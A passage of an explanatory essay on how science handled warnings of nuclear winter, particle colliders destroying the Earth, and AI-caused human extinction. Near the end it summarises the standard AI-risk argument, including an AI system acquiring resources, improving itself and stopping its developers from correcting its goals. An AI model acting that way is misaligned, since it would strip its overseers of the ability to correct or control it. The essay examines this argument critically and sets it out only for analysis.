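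Their main scenario was a 5,000-megaton war, equivalent to five billion tons of TNT. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), it produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, roughly half from urban and suburban fires and a third from wildfires. Black carbon made up 30 per cent of the smoke, and only about 5 per cent of the smoke entered the stratosphere directly. In the model, inland temperatures fell by some 35°C to about −23°C, though the group expected warmth from the oceans to reduce that drop by about 30 per cent. A war of only 100 megatons also caused severe cooling in the model if the bombs fell on city centres, where the fuel is densest.

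The paper presented these figures as first estimates. The model followed a single vertical column of air, so it had no winds and no real oceans, and it used annual average sunlight instead of simulating seasons.

### What NASA did

Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Toon was already using its supercomputer to study how supersonic jets and space shuttles affected the atmosphere, and he told CPR News that nuclear war "was just a matter of putting in a different kind of particle" (*A Colorado professor is warning the world of nuclear winter again*, 2020). A manager might fairly have asked whether a space agency should be studying nuclear war.

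The story that NASA tried to stop the work rests mainly on two books. *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, in Smithsonian magazine, retells their accounts. Sagan's biographer, Keay Davidson, writes that the director of Ames, Clarence Syvertson, was "evidently terrified" of antagonising the Reagan administration. Pollack called Sagan, who worked at Cornell and was the best-known scientist in America, and Sagan got Syvertson to drop his objections. David Grinspoon, a scientist whose father was a close friend of Sagan's, writes that NASA feared politicians would cut its funding in retaliation.

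Syvertson objected, then withdrew his objections after Sagan intervened. The claim about his motive is an inference, as Davidson signals with "evidently", and it comes from writers telling the story from Sagan's side. The magazine's retelling includes neither Syvertson's own reasons nor an order not to publish. The paper came out, and Toon and Pollack still worked at Ames in 1990. This looks more like a manager's nervousness than successful suppression. But it took a celebrity to change Syvertson's mind, and three government scientists with a less famous co-author might not have persuaded him.

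### Publicity before publication

On 30 October 1983, nearly eight weeks before *Science* printed the paper, Sagan described its results in *Parade*, a Sunday supplement that reached more than 10 million Americans. A conference in Washington followed, with a satellite link to Moscow. Alan Robock, a climate scientist who was there, told Science Friday that two Soviet scientists, Aleksandrov and Stenchikov, had done the same calculation and got the same result. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account, quotes one of the conference's promoters, who said the timing was good because reporters had come back from the American invasion of Grenada with little to write about.

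Sagan also wrote an article for *Foreign Affairs*, which cited the TTAPS paper as "in press" and called for cutting the world's nuclear arsenals to a small percentage of their size. He put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe at between 500 and 2,000 warheads, which sounded precise given that the TTAPS paper called its model a first estimate.

Sagan's results had been peer reviewed. About a hundred scientists had gone over them at a closed meeting that April, and *Science* had accepted the paper. But the public was debating the results before most specialists could check the calculations, and readers were presented with the science and the case for disarmament together. Critics could then treat the finding as part of a campaign. Scouras and colleagues report that opponents saw Sagan as using nuclear winter to promote a position he already held.

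Carl Sagan's standing suffered more than his co-authors' did, although Grinspoon says he contributed little to the paper's science. The columnist William F. Buckley Jr. called him "so arrogant he might have been confused with, well, me", and scientists resented him for using his fame for advocacy. In 1992 the National Academy of Sciences declined to elect him. His opponents in the Academy said his research was too slight, while his friends suspected envy. He had been a television star since 1980, so nobody can say how much nuclear winter affected the decision. The Academy gave him a medal for public service two years later. His co-author Turco won a MacArthur fellowship in 1986, which makes it unlikely that the group as a whole was punished.

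### The scientific objections

Other modellers soon found faults that would have counted against the paper whatever it had concluded. A model of a single column of air can't properly represent the winds that carry warmth from the oceans onto the land, or the rain that removes some smoke before it can rise. In 1986 Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at MIT, complained in *Nature* that the whole subject had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity, a harsher charge than the faults in the models justified.

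The National Academy of Sciences' research council reviewed the finding in 1985. It assumed a war of 6,500 megatons and estimated that this would produce 180 million tonnes of smoke, with a range of 20 million to 650 million. It expected cooling of 10 to 20°C within a few weeks. *Climate and Smoke*, a later reappraisal by Turco, Toon and colleagues, gives their 1983 estimate as an average cooling of 10 to 25°C over land, which overlaps heavily with the council's. The council treated severe cooling as a clear possibility, though the thirtyfold range in its smoke estimates left room for much milder outcomes. Toon and Turco sat on the committee, which makes the review less independent than it might appear. It also means that the country's leading scientific body invited two supposedly excluded researchers to help write its assessment.

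Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research made a more damaging revision. Their three-dimensional model included winds and seasons and produced smaller, briefer cooling, which they compared to autumn instead of winter. Writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986, they judged the chance of a global apocalypse to be vanishingly low. Sceptics have quoted that judgement ever since, usually without their warning that even autumn temperatures in July could ruin harvests and starve people far from the fighting. Thompson and Schneider had helped to develop the theory, and they were correcting it in the ordinary way. According to Scouras and colleagues, early 1990s models that represented oceans better and ran longer simulations still gave average land cooling of 10 to 20°C.

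In 1991, Sagan made a forecast that embarrassed the theory's supporters. As Iraq threatened to burn Kuwait's oil wells, he warned on television that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across South Asia. Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells alight. The smoke darkened the Gulf sky at noon and lowered temperatures there by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and Asia's harvests were not disrupted. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, who measured the smoke from aircraft, found that it was less plentiful, less black and shorter-lived than forecasters had expected. Sagan later admitted he had been wrong.

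The Kuwait oil fires should have lowered confidence in the assumptions about soot, and in Sagan as a forecaster. They did not test the effects of a firestorm, because smoke from hundreds of separate wells does not form the single powerful column that a burning city might. Large forest fires in British Columbia in 2017 were a better test of one step. Storm clouds above them injected smoke at about 12 kilometres, and sunlight lifted it to about 23 kilometres over the next two months. Sunlight can therefore lift soot higher if the fire first carries it high enough.

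### The political attacks

Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, promoted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. No such shield would stop every missile, so it would offer little protection if even a modest nuclear exchange could ruin the climate. In 1984 Robert Jastrow and other physicists who favoured SDI formed the George C. Marshall Institute, which pressed news organisations to balance criticism of the plan with favourable views. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue in *Merchants of Doubt* that SDI's supporters attacked Sagan first and then science in general.

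The political critics used many of the scientists' arguments, including that the models were crude and the smoke estimates uncertain, and Teller's use of those arguments did not make them weaker. His inconsistency about uncertainty is more revealing. Smithsonian magazine describes him extrapolating from intelligence about Soviet weapons to the worst case to spur the government into action, whereas he treated uncertainty about nuclear winter as a reason to change nothing. Sagan had a similar weakness, since he publicised the most extreme predictions. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, concludes that political interests seem to have influenced how much attention scientists gave the subject, some of the models' assumptions and the criticisms of them.

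The US government did not suppress the finding. Officials accepted that the danger might be real but kept their policy. Congress held several hearings, and the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation funded research. The National Security Archive (2022) has published a Defense Nuclear Agency briefing from February 1984 that warned of "atmospheric trauma", and Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". When Congress ordered the Pentagon to assess the research in 1985, the Pentagon replied that the findings only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, and therefore for deterrence. Reagan also cited nuclear winter in support of the Strategic Defense Initiative.

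In 1983 scientists at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, the weapons laboratory that Teller had helped to found, wrote an internal study of a full-scale nuclear war. They found that such a war could cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 per cent or more and cool the continents by up to 30°C, according to a National Security Archive report that Portside (2024) reposted. If the laboratory had published the study at once, it would have been hard to dismiss TTAPS as Sagan's propaganda. But weapons laboratories routinely keep much of their work internal, and Livermore scientists published papers on nuclear winter during the next few years.

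The journals' choices are rough evidence against a double standard. *Science* published the alarming paper, and *Foreign Affairs* published both Sagan's call for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals and Thompson and Schneider's less frightening results. On this evidence, the authors faced personal attacks and hesitation from one employer, but nobody kept their conclusion from specialists or the public.

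The finding was then neglected, and by 1994 significant papers on it had almost stopped appearing, although no one had refuted the basic idea. Scouras and colleagues attribute this mainly to the end of the Cold War, and also to impractical policy proposals and the mixing of science with politics.

### How much soot would rise

Research revived in 2007, when Toon, Robock and colleagues studied a war between India and Pakistan. They assumed that each side exploded 50 bombs about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, that each bomb burned 13 square kilometres, and that cities held 11 tonnes of fuel per person. In their climate model, five million tonnes of soot in the upper part of the lower atmosphere cooled the world by 1.25°C and cut rainfall by about 10 per cent.

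In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory got a very different result for a similar war. They simulated a fire, using fuel data from an American suburb, rather than assuming how high the soot would rise. Only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres, and the effect on global temperature was too small to distinguish from natural variation. But when they put five million tonnes directly into the stratosphere, the simulated climate cooled by as much as 2°C. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about the effect of soot in the stratosphere, but their estimates of how much gets there differ by a factor of more than twenty.

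Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that a suburban fire is a poor guide to the mass fires that would follow an attack on crowded cities. The objection is strong because a thinly built suburb has less to burn and is less likely to produce a firestorm. But their figures rely on a rule of thumb about fuel per person and on the area burned at Hiroshima, a largely wooden city, and concrete cities may burn differently. Researchers at Livermore tried to resolve the dispute in 2020. In their simulations, smoke rose higher and cooled the climate more than in the Los Alamos study, but the cooling was shorter than Toon and Robock's group had found.

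Funding alone does not explain the disagreement. The agency that maintains American nuclear warheads funded the Los Alamos study, while Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons and a Swiss government task force on disarmament funded two of the papers that found serious cooling. But the weapons agency also funded Livermore, which contradicted Los Alamos on the main point. A sponsor's interests are a reason to check the assumptions about fuel, but they cannot replace that check.

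Estimates of famine also depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues ran models of crops, fisheries and livestock with a range of soot amounts. They estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. For the first figure they assumed a larger war than in the 2007 study, with several times as much soot, and for the second they assumed 150 million tonnes of soot. They also assumed that countries would stop trading food. The Los Alamos group doubts that this much soot would reach the stratosphere.

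### The 2025 review and the UN panel

Congress ordered a new assessment in 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. The committee heard from Toon, Robock and Bardeen as well as from Reisner and scientists at Livermore. It described four scenarios, from a single explosion to an exchange of 2,000 warheads, but ran no models and did not estimate temperatures or death tolls. It found that the greatest physical uncertainties were about what would burn and what the fires would emit. It also said that many earlier studies had assumed far larger arsenals than now exist. In a review of the report, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) describes scientists as divided.

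The committee recommended that modellers run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming. This would show whether differences come from the physics or the inputs. The committee also wanted better maps of urban fuel and new measurements of smoke from urban fires, because comparing models would not show how a modern city burns.

In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted to set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, the UN's first inquiry of this kind since 1988. UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, reports that 144 countries voted in favour, including China, while Britain, France and Russia voted against. The opposition of three nuclear powers is notable, but it was not suppression of a finding, since the panel had not yet found anything. The panel's 21 members first met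 in September 2025 and held a public consultation in New York in April 2026. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs scheduled a further session in Geneva for September 2026, and the panel's report is due in 2027.

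## Whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth

Unlike the scientists who predicted nuclear winter, who had a model that other specialists could test, most of the people who warned that a particle collider might destroy the Earth had no calculation of their own. They asked how physicists could be sure it would not. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed letters asking whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which was about to start smashing gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, could create a black hole. The theoretical physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. He added that RHIC might conceivably produce "strangelets", lumps of a new form of matter, though he thought a disaster was "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the American lawyer Eric Johnson, traces the strangelet scare to this attempt to reassure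 readers.

The *Sunday Times* followed with a story headed "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". According to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (1999), Brookhaven answered that there was "no chance" of a disaster. The fear returned in 2008, as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, prepared to switch on the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Cartlidge reports in *Law and the end of the world* (2010) that people telephoned the laboratory in tears, begging researchers not to switch the collider on.

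### Strangelets and black holes

Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, and theorists have speculated that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. If so, a negatively charged piece of it, called a strangelet, would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow, and could continue until it had converted the whole Earth.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to examine the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* listed four conditions that must all hold for strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter, to be dangerous. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, strangelets small enough for a collider to make must last long enough to do harm, their stable form must have a negative charge, and a collision must produce one. The reviewers thought all four unlikely and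 knew of no plausible reason why the last two should hold. Collisions between heavy nuclei reach temperatures above a trillion degrees, and *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compared making a strangelet in them to making an ice cube in a furnace.

Under Einstein's theory of gravity, colliding particles attract each other far too weakly to form a black hole at either machine. But Johnson notes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) that later developments in string theory weakened Wilczek's reasons for ruling out black holes. If space has extra dimensions, gravity may be much stronger over very short distances, and the LHC might then make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost at once through a process Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s, although nobody has observed it directly. A disaster would require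 black holes that did not evaporate, stayed inside the Earth and swallowed matter quickly.

### The argument from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are fast protons and nuclei from space that have caused collisions like the LHC's for billions of years. A cosmic-ray proton that hits a stationary target needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision. Ellis and colleagues calculate that about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ particles with at least that energy strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth has a surface area of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so it has survived more than 3 × 10²² of these collisions in 4.5 billion years, or about a hundred thousand times as many as physicists expected from the LHC's whole programme.

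This argument works well against a third fear, that a collision might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already happened in the part of the universe from which their effects could have reached us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions to that total.

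The cosmic-ray argument has a gap for strangelets and black holes. A collider smashes two beams together head-on, so anything new may come out nearly at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, whatever it produces keeps moving at high speed. A strangelet produced by a cosmic ray might break up before it stopped, and a black hole might fly straight through the Earth.

Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon as evidence because it has no atmosphere and its surface contains iron, so cosmic rays there cause collisions between fairly heavy nuclei. They estimated that about 10²⁸ of these collisions had occurred over its lifetime. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, who had links to CERN, pointed out that this proves little if strangelets form only at rest. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), they looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with each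 other in open space. Some of these collisions would leave slow debris, and stars would eventually sweep up any strangelets in it and explode. Astronomers see only a few such explosions per galaxy every thousand years, so Dar's group calculated that the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ for each year RHIC ran. They concluded that the Earth was safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

Even this bound could fail, because a strangelet that lasted slightly longer than a ten-millionth of a second might do harm at RHIC but decay in space long before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues admitted this and relied on theory instead. They protested that no limit is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics. Their complaint is reasonable, but in making it they conceded that the observations alone could not establish safety.

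### Why physicists needed white dwarfs and neutron stars

In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) assumed for the sake of argument that microscopic black holes are stable, contrary to Hawking's prediction. Most black holes made by the LHC would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that formed them are charged. Matter slows charged objects, so the Earth would stop charged black holes made by cosmic rays, up to about half the greatest mass the LHC could produce, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Since both have survived, charged black holes must be harmless.

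A neutral black hole is harder to rule out because it interacts only through gravity. It would hit roughly one particle while passing through the Earth. Even the Sun could not stop it, but the very dense remains of dead stars, white dwarfs and neutron stars, could.

How fast a trapped black hole would grow depends on the "crossover radius", the distance below which gravity becomes stronger than the inverse-square law predicts. If this radius is less than about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would not grow significantly within the natural lifetime of the solar system. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see, some of them more than a billion years old. Every possible value falls in at least one of these ranges, so if such black holes could threaten the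 Earth, they would already have destroyed these stars.

Giddings and Mangano made pessimistic assumptions throughout, with black holes growing as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star. They chose white dwarfs with weak magnetic fields, because a strong field would keep some cosmic rays away. All neutron stars have strong fields, so Giddings and Mangano considered those with a companion star. Cosmic rays hitting the companion would create neutral black holes, which the neutron star's field could not deflect. The neutron star argument is less certain because it depends partly on how many of the most energetic cosmic rays are protons.

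CERN's management had asked Ellis and colleagues to update a 2003 safety review. They relied heavily on this work for black holes and on RHIC's measurements for strangelets, and found no basis for concern.

### Plaga, Rössler and the courts

In August 2008 the German astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected that Giddings and Mangano had missed a case. He described a black hole that emits Hawking radiation but would still swallow matter inside the Earth and give off dangerous amounts of energy, without leaving any trace in existing astronomical observations. Giddings and Mangano replied before the end of the month that his scenario was inconsistent. In 2009 Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, two of the physicists whose model Plaga had used, examined it with a colleague and found no catastrophic growth. The people who answered Plaga had read his paper and checked the calculation, which is how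 a contrarian paper should be treated.

Otto Rössler, a chemist at the University of Tübingen known for his work on chaos theory, claimed that microscopic black holes would not evaporate and could grow exponentially. A CERN physicist met him that July to discuss the claim, then asked Hermann Nicolai, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, to assess Rössler's paper. Nicolai's assessment was harsh, but it addressed faults in the argument. He found that Rössler had misunderstood general relativity and wrote that the paper would not get past the referees of a serious journal.

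Walter Wagner, who had written to *Scientific American* in 1999, was a high-school physics teacher who sued in Honolulu in 2008 to stop the LHC, according to *Breathe easy, the LHC still won't swallow the Earth* (Dacey, 2010). Two courts ruled against him without deciding whether the LHC was safe. The first dismissed the case that September because the American share of the project was too small for US environmental law to apply. In 2010 an appeals court held that Wagner's fear was too speculative to give him standing, and that the US government did not control CERN.

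European courts also rejected challenges. The European Court of Human Rights refused a request by Rössler and others for an emergency order. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected another complaint in 2010, saying that a general distrust of physical laws was not enough to show that harm was possible. Future complainants could at least learn from this ruling what they would have to provide. Johnson thinks judges must be prepared to halt such an experiment if necessary, which is difficult when the alleged harm is the destruction of the Earth and only physicists can follow the evidence.

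### How physicists discussed their doubts

Francesco Calogero, an Italian theoretical physicist, accepted his colleagues' conclusion but disliked how they had reached it. Calogero (2001), in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, an essay first published in 2000, complains of a "lack of candour". Most of the colleagues he consulted seemed to care more about public relations than about presenting the facts objectively, and some dismissed the matter with jokes. Several also insisted that gene manipulation by biologists needed outside oversight because its dangers were real. Calogero calls this a subjective impression and names none of these colleagues, so nobody can check it.

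Calogero understood why scientists wanted to mute the debate. They normally avoid absolute statements, but only an absolute statement will calm a frightened public, and an alarmed public might stop useful research. Physicists also had some reason to be wary of attention. Joseph Kapusta recounts in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) that the FBI put physicists who had reviewed earlier accelerator experiments on its watch list in the case of the Unabomber, who mailed bombs to scientists and others. Calogero still argued that muting the debate makes a silly mistake more likely, and that the public will rightly stop trusting scientists who do it.

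In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, identified mistakes of this kind. He multiplied the published risk bounds by the world's population, then about six billion. Dar's group had set a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's planned ten years, which allows for up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious of the Brookhaven bounds, 10⁻⁵, allows for up to 60,000. Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

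These figures are upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk may be zero. He argued that the limits alone did not justify what physicists had said about them. Dar's group had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but at 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, one catastrophe would be expected in that time. The Brookhaven reviewers' first version, from October 1999, had called a bound of about one in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers removed such remarks after Kent objected, and said that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek fresh authorisation or publicise the change, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original version.

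De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the global population, though regulators compare risks in much this way. Kent cites a British rule for nuclear waste under which the highest acceptable risk is a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing about five people. Scaled to the world's population, this gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Calogero would have accepted 10⁻¹², a thousand times more. The observational bounds on strangelets met neither standard, and no one had agreed on a standard before the machine was built.

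Kent also wanted experts with no stake in the experiments to take part. Brookhaven's director had picked his own reviewers, and one of them, Wit Busza, led an experiment at RHIC. Five physicists wrote the 2008 LHC review. Four of them worked at CERN, including Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written the black-hole paper it relied on. Their employer could not affect astronomical evidence such as the age of a white dwarf, and other physicists could check the published calculations. A stake is more likely to influence how much doubt reviewers are willing to tolerate, which is where Kent found the errors. Calogero admitted that the people who know most are often the keenest to see the results. He proposed using two teams, a "blue" one to assess the danger objectively and a "red" one to try to prove that the experiment was dangerous.

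### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Physicists have not published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano once spoke of less than 10⁻⁴⁰, as Johnson reports in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a number cannot be the whole risk. It gives the chance of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

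P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The first term covers the case where the argument is right, and the second covers the case where it contains a flaw. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, that the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that a catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it were. This gives

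P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ would barely change the result.

A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, though physics may be more reliable. Dar's group needed about 30 steps to reach their bound. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a three-in-1,000 chance of containing one.

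Ord and colleagues gave another example for the LHC, in which society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability that the safety case is flawed and a disaster occurs would have to stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety case had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and that the 2008 review should not be the final word.

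The formula follows from the rules of probability, so any dispute has to be about the numbers, and P(X|not A) is mostly guesswork. A mistake in an argument for safety does not make the experiment dangerous. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real flaw in the case for its safety. The case relied on the Earth's survival, which is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody would be left to observe the alternative. But when they corrected for this, they got an upper limit on the risk of 10⁻¹² per year, well below the earlier limit.

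Using independent arguments also reduces the chance that all of them fail. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for this, because their safety case holds if black holes evaporate, if black holes keep their charge, or if the evidence from dense stars is sound. If each argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the errors were unrelated, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a billion. But the errors may well be related, because the arguments share some physics, and Calogero had warned against multiplying probabilities in such cases.

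### How the critics fared

There is little sign that anyone punished the critics for their conclusions. Kent had financial support from CERN while he worked on his paper. Some critics were ridiculed, however. Dacey, reporting on a talk by Ellis in 2010, wrote that he had half hoped "a gang of doomsday mongers" would gatecrash it. With that phrase he placed the critics outside serious science without examining their arguments.

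The best evidence of a double standard is how quickly a reassuring paper was accepted. Dar's group submitted theirs to *Physics Letters B* on 2 November 1999, and an editor accepted it the next day, according to Calogero, even though it contained the claim about 500 million years. A paper forecasting the end of the world would probably not have been accepted so fast, but nobody seems to have submitted a comparable warning to the same journal, so the double standard remains a suspicion. *Nature* had refused the paper because it thought the subject was not of general interest, and then published a commentary on it. Calogero suspected *Nature* of trying to manage public opinion, but the paper it refused said the collider was safe.

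RHIC started up in 2000 and the LHC began colliding protons in 2009, and neither has caused a disaster. Tegmark and Bostrom's point applies to this record too, because a sudden catastrophe would have left nobody to report it. Physics and astronomy still provide the stronger reasons for thinking the warnings were wrong. LHC experiments have also searched for microscopic black holes and found none.

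## The claim that AI could cause human extinction in academic research

Physicists could answer fears about colliders by pointing to stars that had survived billions of years of cosmic rays. There is no comparable evidence about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, because nobody has built one. Researchers who think such a system might kill everyone have to argue from theory and from the behaviour of weaker systems. Some people who expect that outcome say that universities cannot accept this kind of argument, however good it is.

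### The complaint against universities

funnyfranco (2025), in *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, makes the complaint in its strong form. The writer, who also signs as "A. Nobody" and has no academic career to lose, believes that competition will inevitably produce an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that wipes out humanity. AGI usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person.

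According to the essay, universities reward work on solvable problems. A researcher who wants a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, offers a technique that makes models a little safer, because no referee would pass a paper arguing that nothing will work. Referees also want data, and nobody can collect data on a machine that does not exist. Since grants and promotions go to people who offer solutions, researchers who privately expect extinction soften what they write. The essay blames incentives rather than malice, so it mostly alleges self-censorship and neglect.

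funnyfranco claims that researchers can't publish the conclusion that humanity will not survive AI, but concedes that they can publish papers saying that AI is dangerous, that controlling it is hard, or even that humanity might not survive.

Some of this is plausible. A conference that selects papers for new results has little room for an argument that no result will help, and no one could meet a demand for experiments on superintelligence. But computer scientists do publish proofs that something can't be done, and Minsky and Papert became known as critics of the perceptron through such proofs. Computer scientists expect such a claim to come with a proof, or at least an argument precise enough for someone to find any mistake in it.

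The essay names no academic who lost a job or had a paper rejected for predicting extinction. Its evidence is mainly how people responded to the writer's own work. The essay that set out the main argument scored −13 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and drew no comments. One well-known expert replied without having read it, and some Reddit users told the writer to commit suicide. The abuse is vile, but it came from strangers online. The experts' silence looks like the neglect that most outsiders with a theory experience.

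The writer also posted the essay on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort and funds much of the research on existential risk. David Thorstad, a philosopher who has himself criticised the attention paid to the risk of extinction from AI, explained there why he had downvoted it. The writer had claimed that physicists resisted quantum mechanics because it offended their intuitions. Thorstad replied that academics had developed the theory and accepted it after rigorous tests, which were necessary because many theories in fundamental physics turn out to be false. Another commenter added that Einstein had disputed the interpretation of quantum mechanics, not its findings, and that people were rejecting the essay's arguments because they found them weak.

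funnyfranco replied that the essay's target was the way academics decide whom to take seriously, not rigour itself, and thanked Thorstad for his "unintentional validation". On this view, a reader who votes the essay down in silence confirms its thesis, and so does one who gives reasons. The forum now marks the writer's replies as deleted, though a mirror site preserves the essay and part of the exchange. The deletions don't tell us whether the writer has changed their mind.

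### Whether rejection is a sign of truth

The essay presents neural networks as an idea that academics killed and that later proved right, which is at best half true of the perceptron. Even real cases of outsiders being proved right would be weak evidence, because people remember them and forget the many outsiders who were wrong. A rejection is informative only if we know how often specialists reject true claims and how often they reject false ones.

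Suppose that 1 per cent of startling claims by outsiders are true. Suppose also that specialists are poor judges, who reject 80 per cent of the true claims and 95 per cent of the false ones. Out of 10,000 claims, 100 are true and specialists reject 80 of these. The other 9,900 are false, and specialists reject 9,405 of them. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a rejected claim is true:

P(true | rejected) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.0080 / 0.9485 ≈ 0.0084.

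Rejection therefore lowers the probability that a claim is true from 1 per cent to about 0.8 per cent, even though these specialists reject four out of five true claims.

These numbers are invented, but the probability would fall with any others as long as specialists reject false claims more often than true ones. If they rejected everything, it would stay at 1 per cent. It would rise only if they rejected true claims more often than false ones. funnyfranco comes close to saying this by arguing that the more threatening an idea is, the more a community resists it. But a false prediction of extinction is as threatening as a true one, so discomfort would lead specialists to reject both.

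Sceptics should be cautious for the same reason, because a rejection by judges this poor is hardly evidence against a claim. If specialists rejected only 20 per cent of true claims, a rejection would lower the probability to about 0.2 per cent, a much bigger drop. How much a rejection counts against a claim depends on whether the specialists examined the argument and can tell good arguments from bad ones, and a downvote is poor evidence of either.

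### Possible, likely or certain

People who complain that academics won't discuss extinction from AI often don't distinguish between the claims that it is possible, likely and certain. To show that it is possible, someone has to describe a coherent route to extinction that nobody can rule out. To show that it is likely, they need reasons to expect that route over the alternatives. To show that it is certain, they have to rule out every way it could be avoided, including that AI stops improving, that governments ban the dangerous systems, or that researchers learn to control them.

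*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines extinction as the death of every living human, so a catastrophe that killed billions would not count. People live in widely scattered places, and some depend much less on modern infrastructure than others, so the collapse of civilisation would not necessarily kill everyone. An estimate of the risk also means little unless it specifies a time period.

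*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument that AI might cause human extinction. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep itself running and to acquire resources, a tendency called instrumental convergence. A system that can improve AI might improve itself and quickly become far more capable than people. By the time its developers noticed that it had the wrong goal, it might be able to stop them from correcting it.

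Each of the four steps in this argument is open to dispute. If each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be about 66 per cent. That would be alarming, though short of certainty, and other routes, such as someone using AI to design a pathogen, would add to the risk.

A few academics nevertheless argue that catastrophe is almost certain. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. In an interview that Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed in *Why They Disagree*, he compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, arguing that control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for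 a century or more. His argument shows at most that nobody can guarantee safety, not that disaster will happen. But he is a professor, and he publicly makes almost exactly the claim that funnyfranco thinks no professor can make.

### What journals and archives have accepted

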